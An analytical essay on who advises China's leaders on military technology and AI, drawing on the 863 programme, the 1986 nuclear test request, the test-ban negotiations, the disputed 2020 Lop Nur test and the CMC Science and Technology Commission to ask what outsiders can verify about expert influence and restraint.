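# Expert Advice and Military AI in China: Who Assesses the Technology, and What Outsiders Can Verify

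## Who decides and who advises on military technology in China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has about two million members and answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the government ministries. In 2017 Xi Jinping, who leads both the Party and the army, called for faster "intelligentization", the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces and operations around AI and autonomous systems. The work includes software that helps commanders plan operations, drones that fly in groups, and weapons that could pick their own targets.

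A small circle of Party and military leaders decides which military technologies China builds. Few of them could judge whether a drone's image-recognition software still works in rain, so they turn to scientists, engineers and technically trained officers. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence these advisers gain. Chinese diplomats have said that weapons must stay under human control, and it would help foreign governments to know who inside the system, if anyone, could insist on it.

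### The Party's command of the army

The Central Committee, with about 200 full members, acts for the Party between its five-yearly congresses. The Politburo, which had 24 members at the start of the current term, and its seven-member Standing Committee rank above the Central Committee. When the Central Committee met in October 2026, "a number of experts and scholars" attended without a vote, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026).

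The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the PLA. Formally, China has two such commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, but they have the same members, according to Asia Society's *Military* (2024). The Ministry of National Defense conducts military diplomacy and holds press briefings but does not command the PLA. The key post is CMC chair, which Deng Xiaoping held while leading China through the 1980s, often without a senior government job, according to The Star's *What is China's Central Military Commission and how does it operate* (2026).

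Xi cut the commission from 11 members to seven in 2017. Removals have since left it with two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo in October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Zhang Shengmin's field is internal discipline. Two former members, Zhang Youxia and Li Shangfu, had earlier run the department that manages weapons development, so the commission has lost most of its first-hand experience in that area.

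The commission operates under the "chairman responsibility system", in which the chairman alone decides and answers for all its important work. The state constitution has contained this principle since 1982, but Xi added procedures for applying it, which Holly Snape traces through Party and military documents in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*. The CMC revised its internal work rules at its first executive meeting under Xi, in November 2012, and the Party wrote the system into its charter in 2017. The chairman approves the agenda of CMC meetings and signs every document issued in the commission's name. His approval is also required for "major items", which include the "research, development, importation, and advancement of major weapons and equipment". The work rules are secret; Snape takes the list of major items from a 2018 article by Ou Jianping in a Chinese leadership journal.

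Formally, then, one man decides on a major AI weapon. A 2014 CMC document set up channels to inform him. Subordinates must request instructions and report back, inspectors check on them, and "information services" pass up material that staff have verified and selected. The staff who select this material have influence that isn't set out in any rule.

Specialists disagree about how far the chairman's formal authority extends in practice. Mulvenon, writing in *China Leadership Monitor* when the phrase "CMC chairman responsibility system" first became prominent under Xi, saw it as part of Xi's effort to gather power. Saunders (2026), in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, argues that Xi claimed authority over every military decision but still respected many of the PLA's institutional interests, at least until the latest purges. Deng Yuwen (2026), in *Xi Can Never Trust His Own Military*,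 argues that Xi needs deputies with professional expertise, but that such deputies acquire followings of their own. Snape is less sure that losing these deputies leaves Xi badly informed, because the reporting channels and regional commands remain, though she grants that outsiders cannot tell whether the channels work as designed.

### The bodies that supply technical knowledge

Below the leadership, knowledge about weapons comes from a wide spread of institutions, some in uniform and some civilian.

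| Body | Where it belongs | Its part in military technology |
|---|---|---|
| CMC Science and Technology Commission | CMC | Advises on and funds advanced military research |
| Equipment Development Department | CMC | Manages weapons development, purchasing and testing |
| Academy of Military Sciences | CMC | Studies war and technology; drafts documents for PLA leaders |
| National University of Defense Technology | CMC | Trains technical officers; develops technology for military use |
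| Chinese Academy of Sciences and Chinese Academy of Engineering | State Council (the government cabinet) | Bring together leading scientists and engineers; the Academy of Sciences also runs research institutes |
| State defence companies | State Council, as owner | Design and build aircraft, missiles, ships and drones |
| Arms control department | Foreign Ministry | Prepares and defends China's positions in international talks |
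| University centres | Universities | Publish studies; join Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts of different countries |

The Academy of Military Sciences is the advisory body closest to the PLA's leaders. According to Asia Society, its staff give them information, draft their documents and shape their messages, and it publishes *The Science of Military Strategy*, a guide to doctrine that foreign analysts read closely. Seven civilian universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", supply graduates and research to the defence companies.

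*Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China*, an article in China Brief, a journal published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, describes military research and development that rarely leaves particular firms and institutes. Insiders know each other well and deal little with anyone else. This is a problem for advice, because the people best able to judge a new missile seeker are likely to have studied or worked with the people who built it.

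In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sits above the civilian bodies in this system. It is unrelated to the similarly named CMC Science and Technology Commission. Under the plan that created it, translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the new commission decides on national research priorities and major projects and coordinates military and civilian science. The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. Naughton et al. (2023) expected the wider policy behind the change, which subordinates research to security, to seriously harm Chinese science.

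The plan also kept a National Science and Technology Advisory Commission, which advises the Party leadership on major decisions and reports to the new Party commission. Asia Society calls the advisory commission "a secretive group of experts". The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which had been a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council, lost its role in decisions and became an "academic and professional expert committee" under the new Party commission's leadership. The plan's passage on the ethics committee contains nothing about weapons.

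### One drone project, four kinds of work

"Expert involvement" can mean several things, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose the PLA Navy wants a small attack drone that keeps hunting for targets after jamming cuts its radio link. The project and its numbers are invented, and a real project might proceed differently.

Expert advice comes before the decision. For example, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences might write a paper arguing that an enemy will jam every communications link in the first hour of a war, so a drone must be able to finish its mission on its own. A panel of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission might then read the paper and recommend funding a prototype, but the recommendation is not binding.

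A defence company then builds the prototype, and engineers at a test range assess it. They measure how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol craft. It does so three times in 100 in clear weather and 19 times in 100 in rain. These error rates are factual findings, but whether 19 in 100 is too many is a separate judgment.

Reviewers take up that point by comparing the results with a standard set beforehand, such as a safety limit, a legal duty to spare civilians, or a rule that an operator must be able to call the drone back. This drone is designed to keep flying without a link, so it fails the last standard. Reviewers can send it back to the company if they have real authority, but otherwise their report is only advice.

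The file then goes to the chairman, who can cancel the drone or approve it, even over the reviewers' objection. He may weigh things that no engineer looked at, such as the budget or what the United States Navy is building.

In a small and closed industry, one person may do several of these jobs. An academician who helped design the drone's software could sit on the panel that recommended funding and later on the committee that accepts the test results. The project would then have several expert signatures but only one expert's opinion behind them. An outsider who finds a famous scientist's name attached to a weapon therefore learns little without knowing which job the scientist did.

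### Consultation, technocratic governance and epistemic communities

The weakest form of expert influence is consultation. A leader picks the question, experts answer it, and the leader does as he likes.

Technocratic governance requires more than consulting experts. Technical experts and technical criteria must decide what is done, more than public or legal challenges do. A country can consult thousands of scientists and still have very little technocratic governance. The imaginary drone would fall under it if a known error rate automatically stopped the project, however much an admiral wanted the drone.

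The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. His definition appears in *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, tests of what counts as valid knowledge, and a practical policy project. *Rethinking epistemic communities twenty years later* (2012) argues, against much of the later research, that members need not all be scientists, so arms control diplomats and military officers could belong.

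Such a network gains influence when policymakers are uncertain and ask it for help. In Haas's account, they also hand over some of the responsibility. Over time the experts can change what a government believes its own interests to be, which they could not do just by answering set questions. An epistemic community would be at work if, for example, Chinese specialists convinced the leadership that drones it could not recall might start a war nobody wanted, and the leadership came to see limiting them as good for China.

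Haas restricted the idea in two ways that matter a good deal for weapons. First, it covers knowledge of how a social or physical process works, not guesses about another state's intentions or estimates of what a state can achieve alone. His theory therefore applies to the question of what happens when two navies' drones meet and neither side can recall its own, but not to whether a state can build the drone. Second, he held that power limits what experts can do. In the same issue, G. John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War found that experts could agree only in areas removed from politics, a condition that weapons development in China hardly meets.

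### Engineers in the Party leadership

Many of China's leaders trained as engineers, but their careers alone don't show how much influence experts have. The best evidence on their careers concerns the defence industry. China Brief counted officials who had made their careers in defence companies or on the staff of the Seven Sons universities before they reached vice-ministerial rank. The 2017 Central Committee had 17 such officials, none of whom sat on the Politburo. The 2022 committee had 15, four of whom reached the Politburo: Liu Guozhong, Zhang Guoqing, Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun.

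The group has risen in rank but shrunk slightly. Its provincial presence fell more sharply, from senior posts in 13 localities to six. None of its members has reached the Standing Committee. The Party has since expelled Ma on corruption charges, as AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026) reported, which leaves three of the four. The category is also loose, since it includes both Yuan, who spent 28 years in the aerospace sector, and Liu, who spent three in the ordnance industry in the early 1980s.

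A degree in aeronautics does not bind a leader with Yuan's background to expert advice. He would be bound only if he had to accept someone else's refusal. His own knowledge may be decades old and unrelated to machine learning, and it may make him readier to overrule specialists. He may also have an interest in the outcome. A former missile executive may understand a test report better than his colleagues do and still favour the missile because of his ties to the industry. China Brief describes these officials as a cohesive group, distinct from technocrats in general, and well placed to steer money and policy towards the industry in which they made their careers.

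### Restraint, verification and transparency

Restraint means not building, deploying or using a capability that a state could have, whether or not the state has promised to hold back. If a Chinese drone never appears because its software never worked, China has shown no restraint, though foreign satellite images would look the same as if it had.

Verification means using evidence, rather than a state's word, to establish whether the state is keeping a commitment. It requires a commitment precise enough to test and an observable sign that would be different if the state broke that commitment.

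Transparency is broader and covers how well outsiders can see who decides, on what advice, and with what result. By this measure, the Chinese system does poorly even on simple facts. The Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, but the public learned only 15 months later that Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, led it. South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* noted that his role came out in a report about a speech to scientists. Asia Society calls the Central Military Commission "extremely opaque" and finds that it almost never publicises its meetings.

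The United States is also secretive about military AI. American agencies must publish inventories of their uses of AI, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*). Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend looking for indirect traces and cite a precedent from 1954, when the economist Armen Alchian worked out from public share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. Their own method is to run a detector of machine-written text over government publications. In the 2026 work briefings of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the detector flagged about 11 percent of the average document as AI-generated, compared with almost nothing in 2021. This is evidence about how officials draft briefings but not about weapons, and indirect evidence is often a step or two removed from what the observer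 wants to know.

### Three accounts of what the experts do

Researchers can read the same institutions in at least three ways.

The most hopeful reading is that scientists recognize a danger before politicians do, compare notes with foreign colleagues, and persuade their own leaders that a limit would serve the country. This model comes from nuclear arms control. Haas counts Emanuel Adler's study of it, in the 1992 issue, among the cases in which experts framed a problem early and so shaped later negotiations. To support this reading for China, one would want dated advice, a later policy change in the same direction, and no stronger motive for the change. The last condition is the hardest to establish. Leaders also choose their advisers, and may promote scientists who recommend what they already plan to do.

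On a second view, experts serve goals that the leadership has already chosen. The Party wants a stronger army and asks its engineers how to get one, how soon and at what cost, but the question of whether to build a weapon at all never comes up. The mandate of the Central Science and Technology Commission and the promotions from the defence industry both fit this view. Experts in this role still have some power, because an honest report that a drone cannot distinguish a fishing boat from a patrol craft may delay the drone for years, and foreigners could easily mistake that delay for restraint.

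The most suspicious reading is that diplomats, lawyers and academics produce definitions and principles that sound like limits but exclude nothing the PLA plans to build. A public commitment so narrow or vague that no project would have to change because of it would support this reading. But once a government has published a definition, other governments can quote it back and its own specialists can cite it in arguments at home, whatever purpose officials had in writing it.

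All three could be true at once of different people, such as a physicist in a Track II dialogue, an engineer at a missile company, and a diplomat in Geneva. Secrecy also makes it harder to choose between the three, because a leadership that privately took a warning seriously may look the same from outside as one that never heard it.

Progress has to come from studying particular cases, and four questions apply to each. Who gave the advice, and which institution paid and promoted them? Was the advice about whether to build something, how to build it, or how to describe it? What visible effect followed, in a budget, a treaty vote, a weapon or a rule? How much of this could an outsider see at the time, without relying on what Chinese officials or the experts chose to tell later?

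## The weapons scientists' letters of 1986 and the nuclear test ban

In 1986 two groups of Chinese weapons scientists wrote to the country's leaders. One group wanted a national programme for high technology, and the other wanted more nuclear tests soon, because its members expected a treaty to ban them. The leaders agreed to both requests. Ten years later China stopped testing and signed that treaty, although many people in the weapons laboratories wanted to continue. Enough of those involved later published recollections or gave interviews that outsiders can trace how the advice led to decisions, which is rarely possible for Chinese weapons policy.

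### How the 863 programme began

Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted a letter to Deng Xiaoping and spent more than a month revising it. The nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang, the radio engineer Chen Fangyun and the spacecraft control specialist Yang Jiachi signed it with him. They submitted it on 3 March 1986 as a proposal for "tracking" the world's strategic high technology. Two days later Deng wrote that the matter needed a quick decision, according to *863计划* (Liu 2019), a Chinese magazine's history of the programme that followed. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the letter.

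The United States had announced its "Star Wars" missile defence plan, Western Europe and Japan had technology programmes of their own, and the four scientists feared that China would miss a technological revolution. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), they argued that decades of concentration on weapons had crippled civilian science, and asked for an elite project in fields from biotechnology to space. The complaint was surprising from veterans of the missile and space programmes, though a big new state programme would also need people like them to run it.

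According to Ray's *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (2015), a US National Defense University study of China's neutron bomb, Wang Daheng gave the letter to a former office mate, Zhang Hong, who had married Deng Xiaoping's daughter, rather than sending it through the ministries. The speed of the answer, which came in two days, therefore reflects Wang's connections as well as his argument.

The scientists' letter may also be weaker evidence of persuasion than the official story suggests. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* describes four scientists proposing the programme and a far-sighted Deng Xiaoping approving it. *Futurists of Beijing*, a study of how the American futurist Alvin Toffler's ideas spread in China, restores Zhao Ziyang to the account. Zhao was premier at the time, and the Party removed him from power in 1989. He and his advisers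 had already been arguing for policies to meet a global "New Technological Revolution", and Deng himself had called science and technology a productive force in 1978. The leadership was already at least partly receptive, so the letter probably did more to fix the shape and timing of the programme than to change anyone's mind about the need for one.

The government made the programme public that November. It covered lasers, space, biotechnology, information technology, automation, energy and new materials, many of which had both military and civilian uses. The government set up a committee of specialists for each field, which chose projects and divided the money among competing institutes. Until then, ministries had mostly assigned work to their own institutes.

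The political scientist Evan Feigenbaum traces this way of working to the nuclear and missile programmes. According to the subtitle of his *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'*, "bomb makers" remade Beijing's priorities, policies and institutions. In *China's Techno-Warriors*, Feigenbaum (2003) finds it a paradox that a military approach to technology that took shape under the severe foreign threats of 1950 to 1969 persisted in perhaps the safest period China had known since the 1840s.

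The leadership first chose which fields the 863 program would cover. But within its field, an 863 committee came close to technocratic governance, since specialists used technical criteria to decide which laser project to fund.

### The bomb designers' request for more tests

In 1986, Deng Jiaxian, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb, was dying of cancer. He asked two colleagues, Yu Min and Hu Side, to come to his hospital bed, and together they wrote a report to the Central Committee about work that remained unfinished.

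The designers had to make warheads small and light enough for a new generation of missiles. A thermonuclear warhead works in two stages: a fission bomb, called the primary, explodes first, and its energy sets off a second, fusion stage. Designers save weight by shrinking the primary, but if they shrink it too far, the second stage fails. Yu Min described the search for the smallest workable primary as "drawing near a precipice". Calculations could bring the designers close to that minimum, but they needed a test explosion to find out whether the calculations were right.

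A test in December 1984 had confirmed the main principles, but the device was not a usable weapon. China then stopped testing for 30 months. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a moratorium on Soviet tests and pressed the United States to agree to a treaty.

The three designers reasoned that the other nuclear powers would soon no longer need to test, having learned what they needed. The United States and the Soviet Union had each set off hundreds of devices, while China had set off 32. A ban would then do little to limit their programs, and political pressure for one could grow. It would leave China with unfinished designs. The designers therefore asked to speed up testing while it was still possible.

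Like Wang Daheng, they used personal ties to get their report straight to Deng Xiaoping. Ray suggests they did so because the laboratories had lost political influence. General Zhang Aiping, their strongest patron, had retired in September 1985. The Central Committee approved the report and supplied the money.

Their forecast was right, as a ban came ten years later. But they also had a stake in making it, because they were asking for their own programme to survive while Deng Xiaoping was moving money from the army to the civilian economy. One of their colleagues, Xue Bencheng, later recalled that funds for tests were hard to get and that weapons scientists had to "stress politics".

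China resumed testing on 5 June 1987 with a large underground explosion, presumably to finish a warhead for the DF-5, its long-range missile. It tested a neutron bomb in September 1988. Between 1990 and 1996 it carried out 11 more tests, most likely to develop warheads for the mobile DF-31 and the submarine-launched JL-2.

The neutron bomb is the only weapon in this history that a Chinese specialist is known to have argued against in print. It is a small nuclear device that kills mainly by radiation and does less blast damage, and Zhang Aiping wanted it to use against Soviet tanks. Some designers objected in the late 1970s that it would distract them from shrinking the larger warheads. They gave in, then saved effort by working on the physics the two projects shared. Liu Huaqiu, who took part in the tests, wrote in 1988 that the weapon contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons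 first, made little sense on an almost empty border, and cost too much. He preferred precision-guided conventional weapons, but still wanted China to master the neutron bomb and keep it as a "technology reserve".

That is roughly what happened. Ray found no evidence that China ever deployed the weapon, and no single reason why it apparently did not. By 1988 the Soviet threat had eased, the weapon's patron had gone, and the United States and France were giving up their own. Tong Zhao's *The Bomb is Back* (2026), a review of recent books on China's arsenal, credits the decision to Deng Xiaoping and like-minded officials, who thought that a weapon with such a low threshold for use conflicted with a strategy of deterrence. Liu Huaqiu's articles may have helped, but nobody has shown that they did. Foreigners could detect the 1988 explosion but had no comparable way to observe the decision not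 to deploy the weapon.

### Testing against a deadline

In October 1993 China promised to help conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996". Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994. The Mexican diplomat who chaired them hoped to finish by the spring of 1995, but the nuclear powers blocked him. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, attributes China's part in this to its wish to continue testing.

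Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, count six Chinese nuclear tests in the 25 months to July 1996, about twice the country's long-run average rate. In two of those years, China tested in July or August, outside its usual testing season. Officials in Beijing told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that China had the fewest warheads of the five nuclear powers and needed the tests to close a technological gap, much the same case the weapons designers had made in 1986.

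In Geneva, meanwhile, the Chinese delegation wanted an exception for "peaceful nuclear explosions", such as blasts for large engineering works. But a designer can also learn about bombs from a device made to dig a canal. Gill and Medeiros think this demand and China's objections on inspection probably gave the test programme more time.

The timing supports them. In June 1996 the Chinese government announced that it would test once more before September and then stop. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Treaty Talks, Drops Call for Nuclear Tests* reported that China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, accepted a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions that same month, to be reconsidered at a review conference about ten years later. In July China conducted its last test and began a moratorium. It signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996 but has never ratified it.

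The weapons laboratories and much of the PLA had opposed ending tests so soon. They held that China was "not technically ready", though they did not reject a ban in principle. American laboratories had the money and data to keep old warheads reliable without explosions, and the United States might one day build missile defences that could stop a small Chinese force. The Foreign Ministry answered that China's standing as a responsible power was at stake, and that a treaty would also discourage other countries from acquiring the bomb and help secure the peaceful surroundings the economy needed. The leaders sided with the ministry.

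The two camps did not divide neatly along institutional lines. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, publicly resisted signing a ban without conditions, while Zou Yunhua, a PLA officer who served on the delegation in Geneva, had written in January 1994 that a ban was inevitable.

In 1996 the weapons scientists lost the argument over further tests, but by then they had already received most of a decade of the testing they requested in 1986. China's government stated in 1999 that it had mastered both the neutron bomb and warhead miniaturization in the 1970s and 1980s. Hui Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, also concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some outsiders had supposed. Because of the designers' earlier success, the leadership gave up less by overruling them later. Accounts of the test ban as a triumph of scientific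 restraint are incomplete if they omit the tests that came before it.

### The fight over inspection

Treaty inspectors may need to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to look for signs of a nuclear explosion. Chinese negotiators worried that a rival could request such a visit as a cover for spying on a secret military site. They were especially wary of requests based on American satellites and agents rather than on the treaty's own monitoring stations. The final text lets a government use its own technical intelligence, within international law, but an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

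*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Zou Yunhua's 1998 account for Stanford University, lists inspection as one of two points on which China held out in the last stage of the talks. The other was a demand that every state able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan, join before the treaty could enter into force. Zou was a delegate and naturally presents the Chinese side as serious and constructive. But the delegation submitted many working papers and revisions to the draft, including on verification, which required people who understood how to detect an explosion.

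Many of those people came from the weapons complex. The Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which does theoretical work for the bomb programme, had a division for arms control research. One of its physicists, Sun Xiangli, published a study of the ban at Stanford. The military's leading voice on arms control was General Qian Shaojun, another physicist. Du Xiangwan edited a Chinese handbook on the science of nuclear arms control. Specialists outside the laboratories also took part. For example, *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响* (Shen 1993), published in a Fudan University journal, set out how China might respond if President Clinton pushed for an end to testing.

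Foreign contacts helped the group to grow. Some Americans had visited China's nuclear laboratories in earlier years, and Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* attributes their welcome mostly to "a simple yearning for scientific respect" among people who had worked in secret for decades. After the signing, American and Chinese specialists simulated inspections in joint exercises, which Filarowski described to a seminar in Shanghai (*Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*, 1998). In 1997 the Foreign Ministry opened its arms control department, headed by Sha Zukang.

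Gill and Medeiros saw like-minded specialists beginning to form groups across institutions and take outside advice, even from foreigners. This resembles the start of an epistemic community, a network of experts whom leaders consult when they are unsure. But the laboratory members had mostly argued for more tests, and although they shared technical knowledge with the diplomats, they disagreed about what China should do with it.

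### Did China learn, or adapt?

In "Learning versus Adaptation" (*The China Journal*, January 1996), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether learning or adaptation explained China's growing cooperation on arms control. A government learns when its basic beliefs about security change, for example if China came to think that a limit on everyone's weapons made it safer. A government adapts when it keeps its old beliefs but changes its tactics because refusing to cooperate would now do it more harm. Johnston leaned towards adaptation. Either process can lead a government to sign the same treaty, so the evidence has to come from what led up to the signing and what the government did afterwards.

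Much of what led up to China's acceptance of the test ban looks like pressure. Japan suspended grant aid after the Chinese test of May 1995. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan formally protested on environmental grounds. After France finished its tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Developing countries, which China claimed to champion, wanted the ban. Gill and Medeiros also note that the argument in Beijing was about national interest, with little sign that the leaders had come to believe in security through cooperation.

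However, the test ban was the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to cap its own weapons under verification, and it did so over military objections. Earlier nuclear agreements it had joined, such as those covering Antarctica and the seabed, had required almost nothing of it. China also did not openly resume testing once the pressure eased. The Independent quoted Sha Zukang as promising that China would carry out no tests before its legislature ratified the treaty. A government that had merely bowed to the circumstances of 1996 might have found a reason to resume since then, though China may have already had the designs it needed.

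The later growth of the arsenal makes it harder to believe that top leaders learned. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston judged that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two or three times larger, and listed its arms control commitments among four factors that would decide whether it did. US government estimates cited by Tong Zhao put the arsenal at about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 in 2025. The test ban could not prevent this growth, because a state can build many copies of a warhead it has already tested.

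Tong Zhao adds that many of China's own nuclear policy experts take no part in internal discussions of nuclear strategy. In 2019 Fu Cong, then head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told an international conference that launching on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He apparently did not know that the PLA was working towards that capability. Some specialists may well have changed their beliefs in the 1990s, but if so, they do not seem to have persuaded the leadership or the PLA, and adaptation remains the better explanation of the 1996 decision.

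### What a nuclear test leaves behind

A promise not to test nuclear weapons is easier to check than most promises about weapons, because a nuclear explosion leaves physical traces, while software for an autonomous weapon leaves none comparable. The explosion shakes the ground differently from an earthquake. It pushes rock outward and produces strong compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. An underground test may also leak radioactive gas that instruments can detect far away.

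The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that record waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material. The CTBTO (2026) puts their detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. China cannot switch off the whole network, and one of the stations closest to its test site at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, is in Kazakhstan.

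Explosions below that threshold are harder to detect. Using records of earlier explosions at a known site as templates may lower the detection limit to a few tons or less. A tester can make detection harder by "decoupling", which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that decoupling had once reduced the apparent force of a test in salt by a factor of 70. The report gives an expected factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur. A 300-ton explosion there would then look like one of between 7.5 and 15 tons.

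### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide them. The United States had voiced suspicions about Lop Nur since 2019 but had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty.

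The CTBTO stated the same day that its system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that date, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the CTBTO's finding, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026).

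On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) disclosed that its network had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at that time. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as the one in Kazakhstan. The estimated locations are about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far too small for the CTBTO to judge their cause from these data alone.

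The two statements are compatible, but the second gives Li Song less support, because a network that reliably identifies tests above 500 tonnes cannot rule out a smaller one. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. However, a natural earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

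Each side's critics can point to a motive. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis", which gave his officials a reason to find a Chinese test. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, cites press reports that some officials in Trump's first term had considered a demonstration explosion to put pressure on Beijing and Moscow. China could benefit from a small secret test. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. The public evidence proves neither the American charge nor China's denial.

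An inspection might settle the question. Chinese scientists drilled into the site of a May 1983 test and brought up radioactive samples, and inspectors could look for similar traces. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 countries listed in its annex. Nine have not ratified it, including China and the United States. China helped to set this condition in 1996 by insisting that every state able to test must join first, and as a result it cannot now use a treaty inspection to answer the accusation.

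The United States has tried to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to learn what its instruments would record from a decoupled nuclear explosion, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

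## The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission

In 1986 a group of scientists sent a letter to Deng Xiaoping through his son-in-law. By 2016 the PLA had a permanent office for scientific advice and research funding, the CMC Science and Technology Commission. Its first two directors, Liu Guozhi and Zhao Xiaozhe, were members of China's national academies of science and engineering. Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (August 2026) reported that both men's names had disappeared from the academies' membership lists.

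### From a department's committee to an organ of the CMC

The PLA created the General Armaments Department in 1998 to buy, test and manage weapons for all its services. The department had its own Science and Technology Committee, made up of senior scientists and engineers. Zhu Guangya, a physicist who had helped lead the nuclear weapons programme, chaired it in its early years. He had also been the first president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The committee's standing groups of specialists, in fields such as precision guidance and stealth, advised the department on which technologies to fund.

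This arrangement had an obvious weakness, because a specialist who thought a missile programme was failing had to tell the department running it.

Xi Jinping announced a reorganisation of the PLA in November 2015. In January 2016 he dissolved the four general departments, which had handled staff work, politics, logistics and weapons, and put 15 smaller organs directly under the CMC. The Equipment Development Department took over buying and testing weapons. The old committee's work passed to the separate CMC Science and Technology Commission, so the scientists no longer reported to the people who bought the weapons. Liu, a specialist in high-power microwaves, became the commission's director.

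The Ministry of National Defense announced that the new body would strengthen the strategic management of defence science, promote homegrown innovation, and coordinate military and civilian research. None of these tasks requires it to judge whether a weapon is safe, lawful or wise to build. China has not published the full mandate, which may go further.

In July 2017 a state television documentary revealed that the CMC had set up a steering committee for military scientific research earlier that year. The committee's name suggests that it sets the overall direction while the CMC Science and Technology Commission runs programmes, but this is an inference. China has not published the committee's membership or explained which body prevails when the two disagree.

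Other parts of the PLA also guide research. By early 2018 the Academy of Military Sciences had recruited more than 120 scientists from across the armed forces for its own laboratories. The Strategic Support Force, a service created in 2015 for space, cyber and electronic warfare, probably had the largest role in AI. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told a US congressional commission that it appeared to control most of the PLA's resources and authority for developing AI. The PLA broke up the force two months after that testimony. If Stokes was right, Liu and Zhao advised on military AI and paid for early research, but the Strategic Support Force controlled most of the resources.

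### From a research guideline to a contract

Evidence of how the CMC Science and Technology Commission works is scattered, but there is enough for an outline. University research offices post notices about its grants, and professors mention in their biographies that they sit on its expert groups.

Each expert group covers one field. Its members discuss what the PLA lacks and help draft research guidelines, which describe a problem and may set a performance target. A university then tells its staff that a call for proposals is open. The notice often leaves out the topic, and an interested professor has to go to a secure office to read the guideline. A panel of reviewers compares the proposals, and the winners face further reviews during the work and when it ends.

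The calls and the expert groups are documented, but the claim that the same people write the guidelines and judge the proposals is an inference. This overlap is likely in narrow fields, where few people have both the knowledge and the security clearance, but outsiders cannot check it without public lists of reviewers. They also cannot tell how often a panel rejects a project that a senior officer wants.

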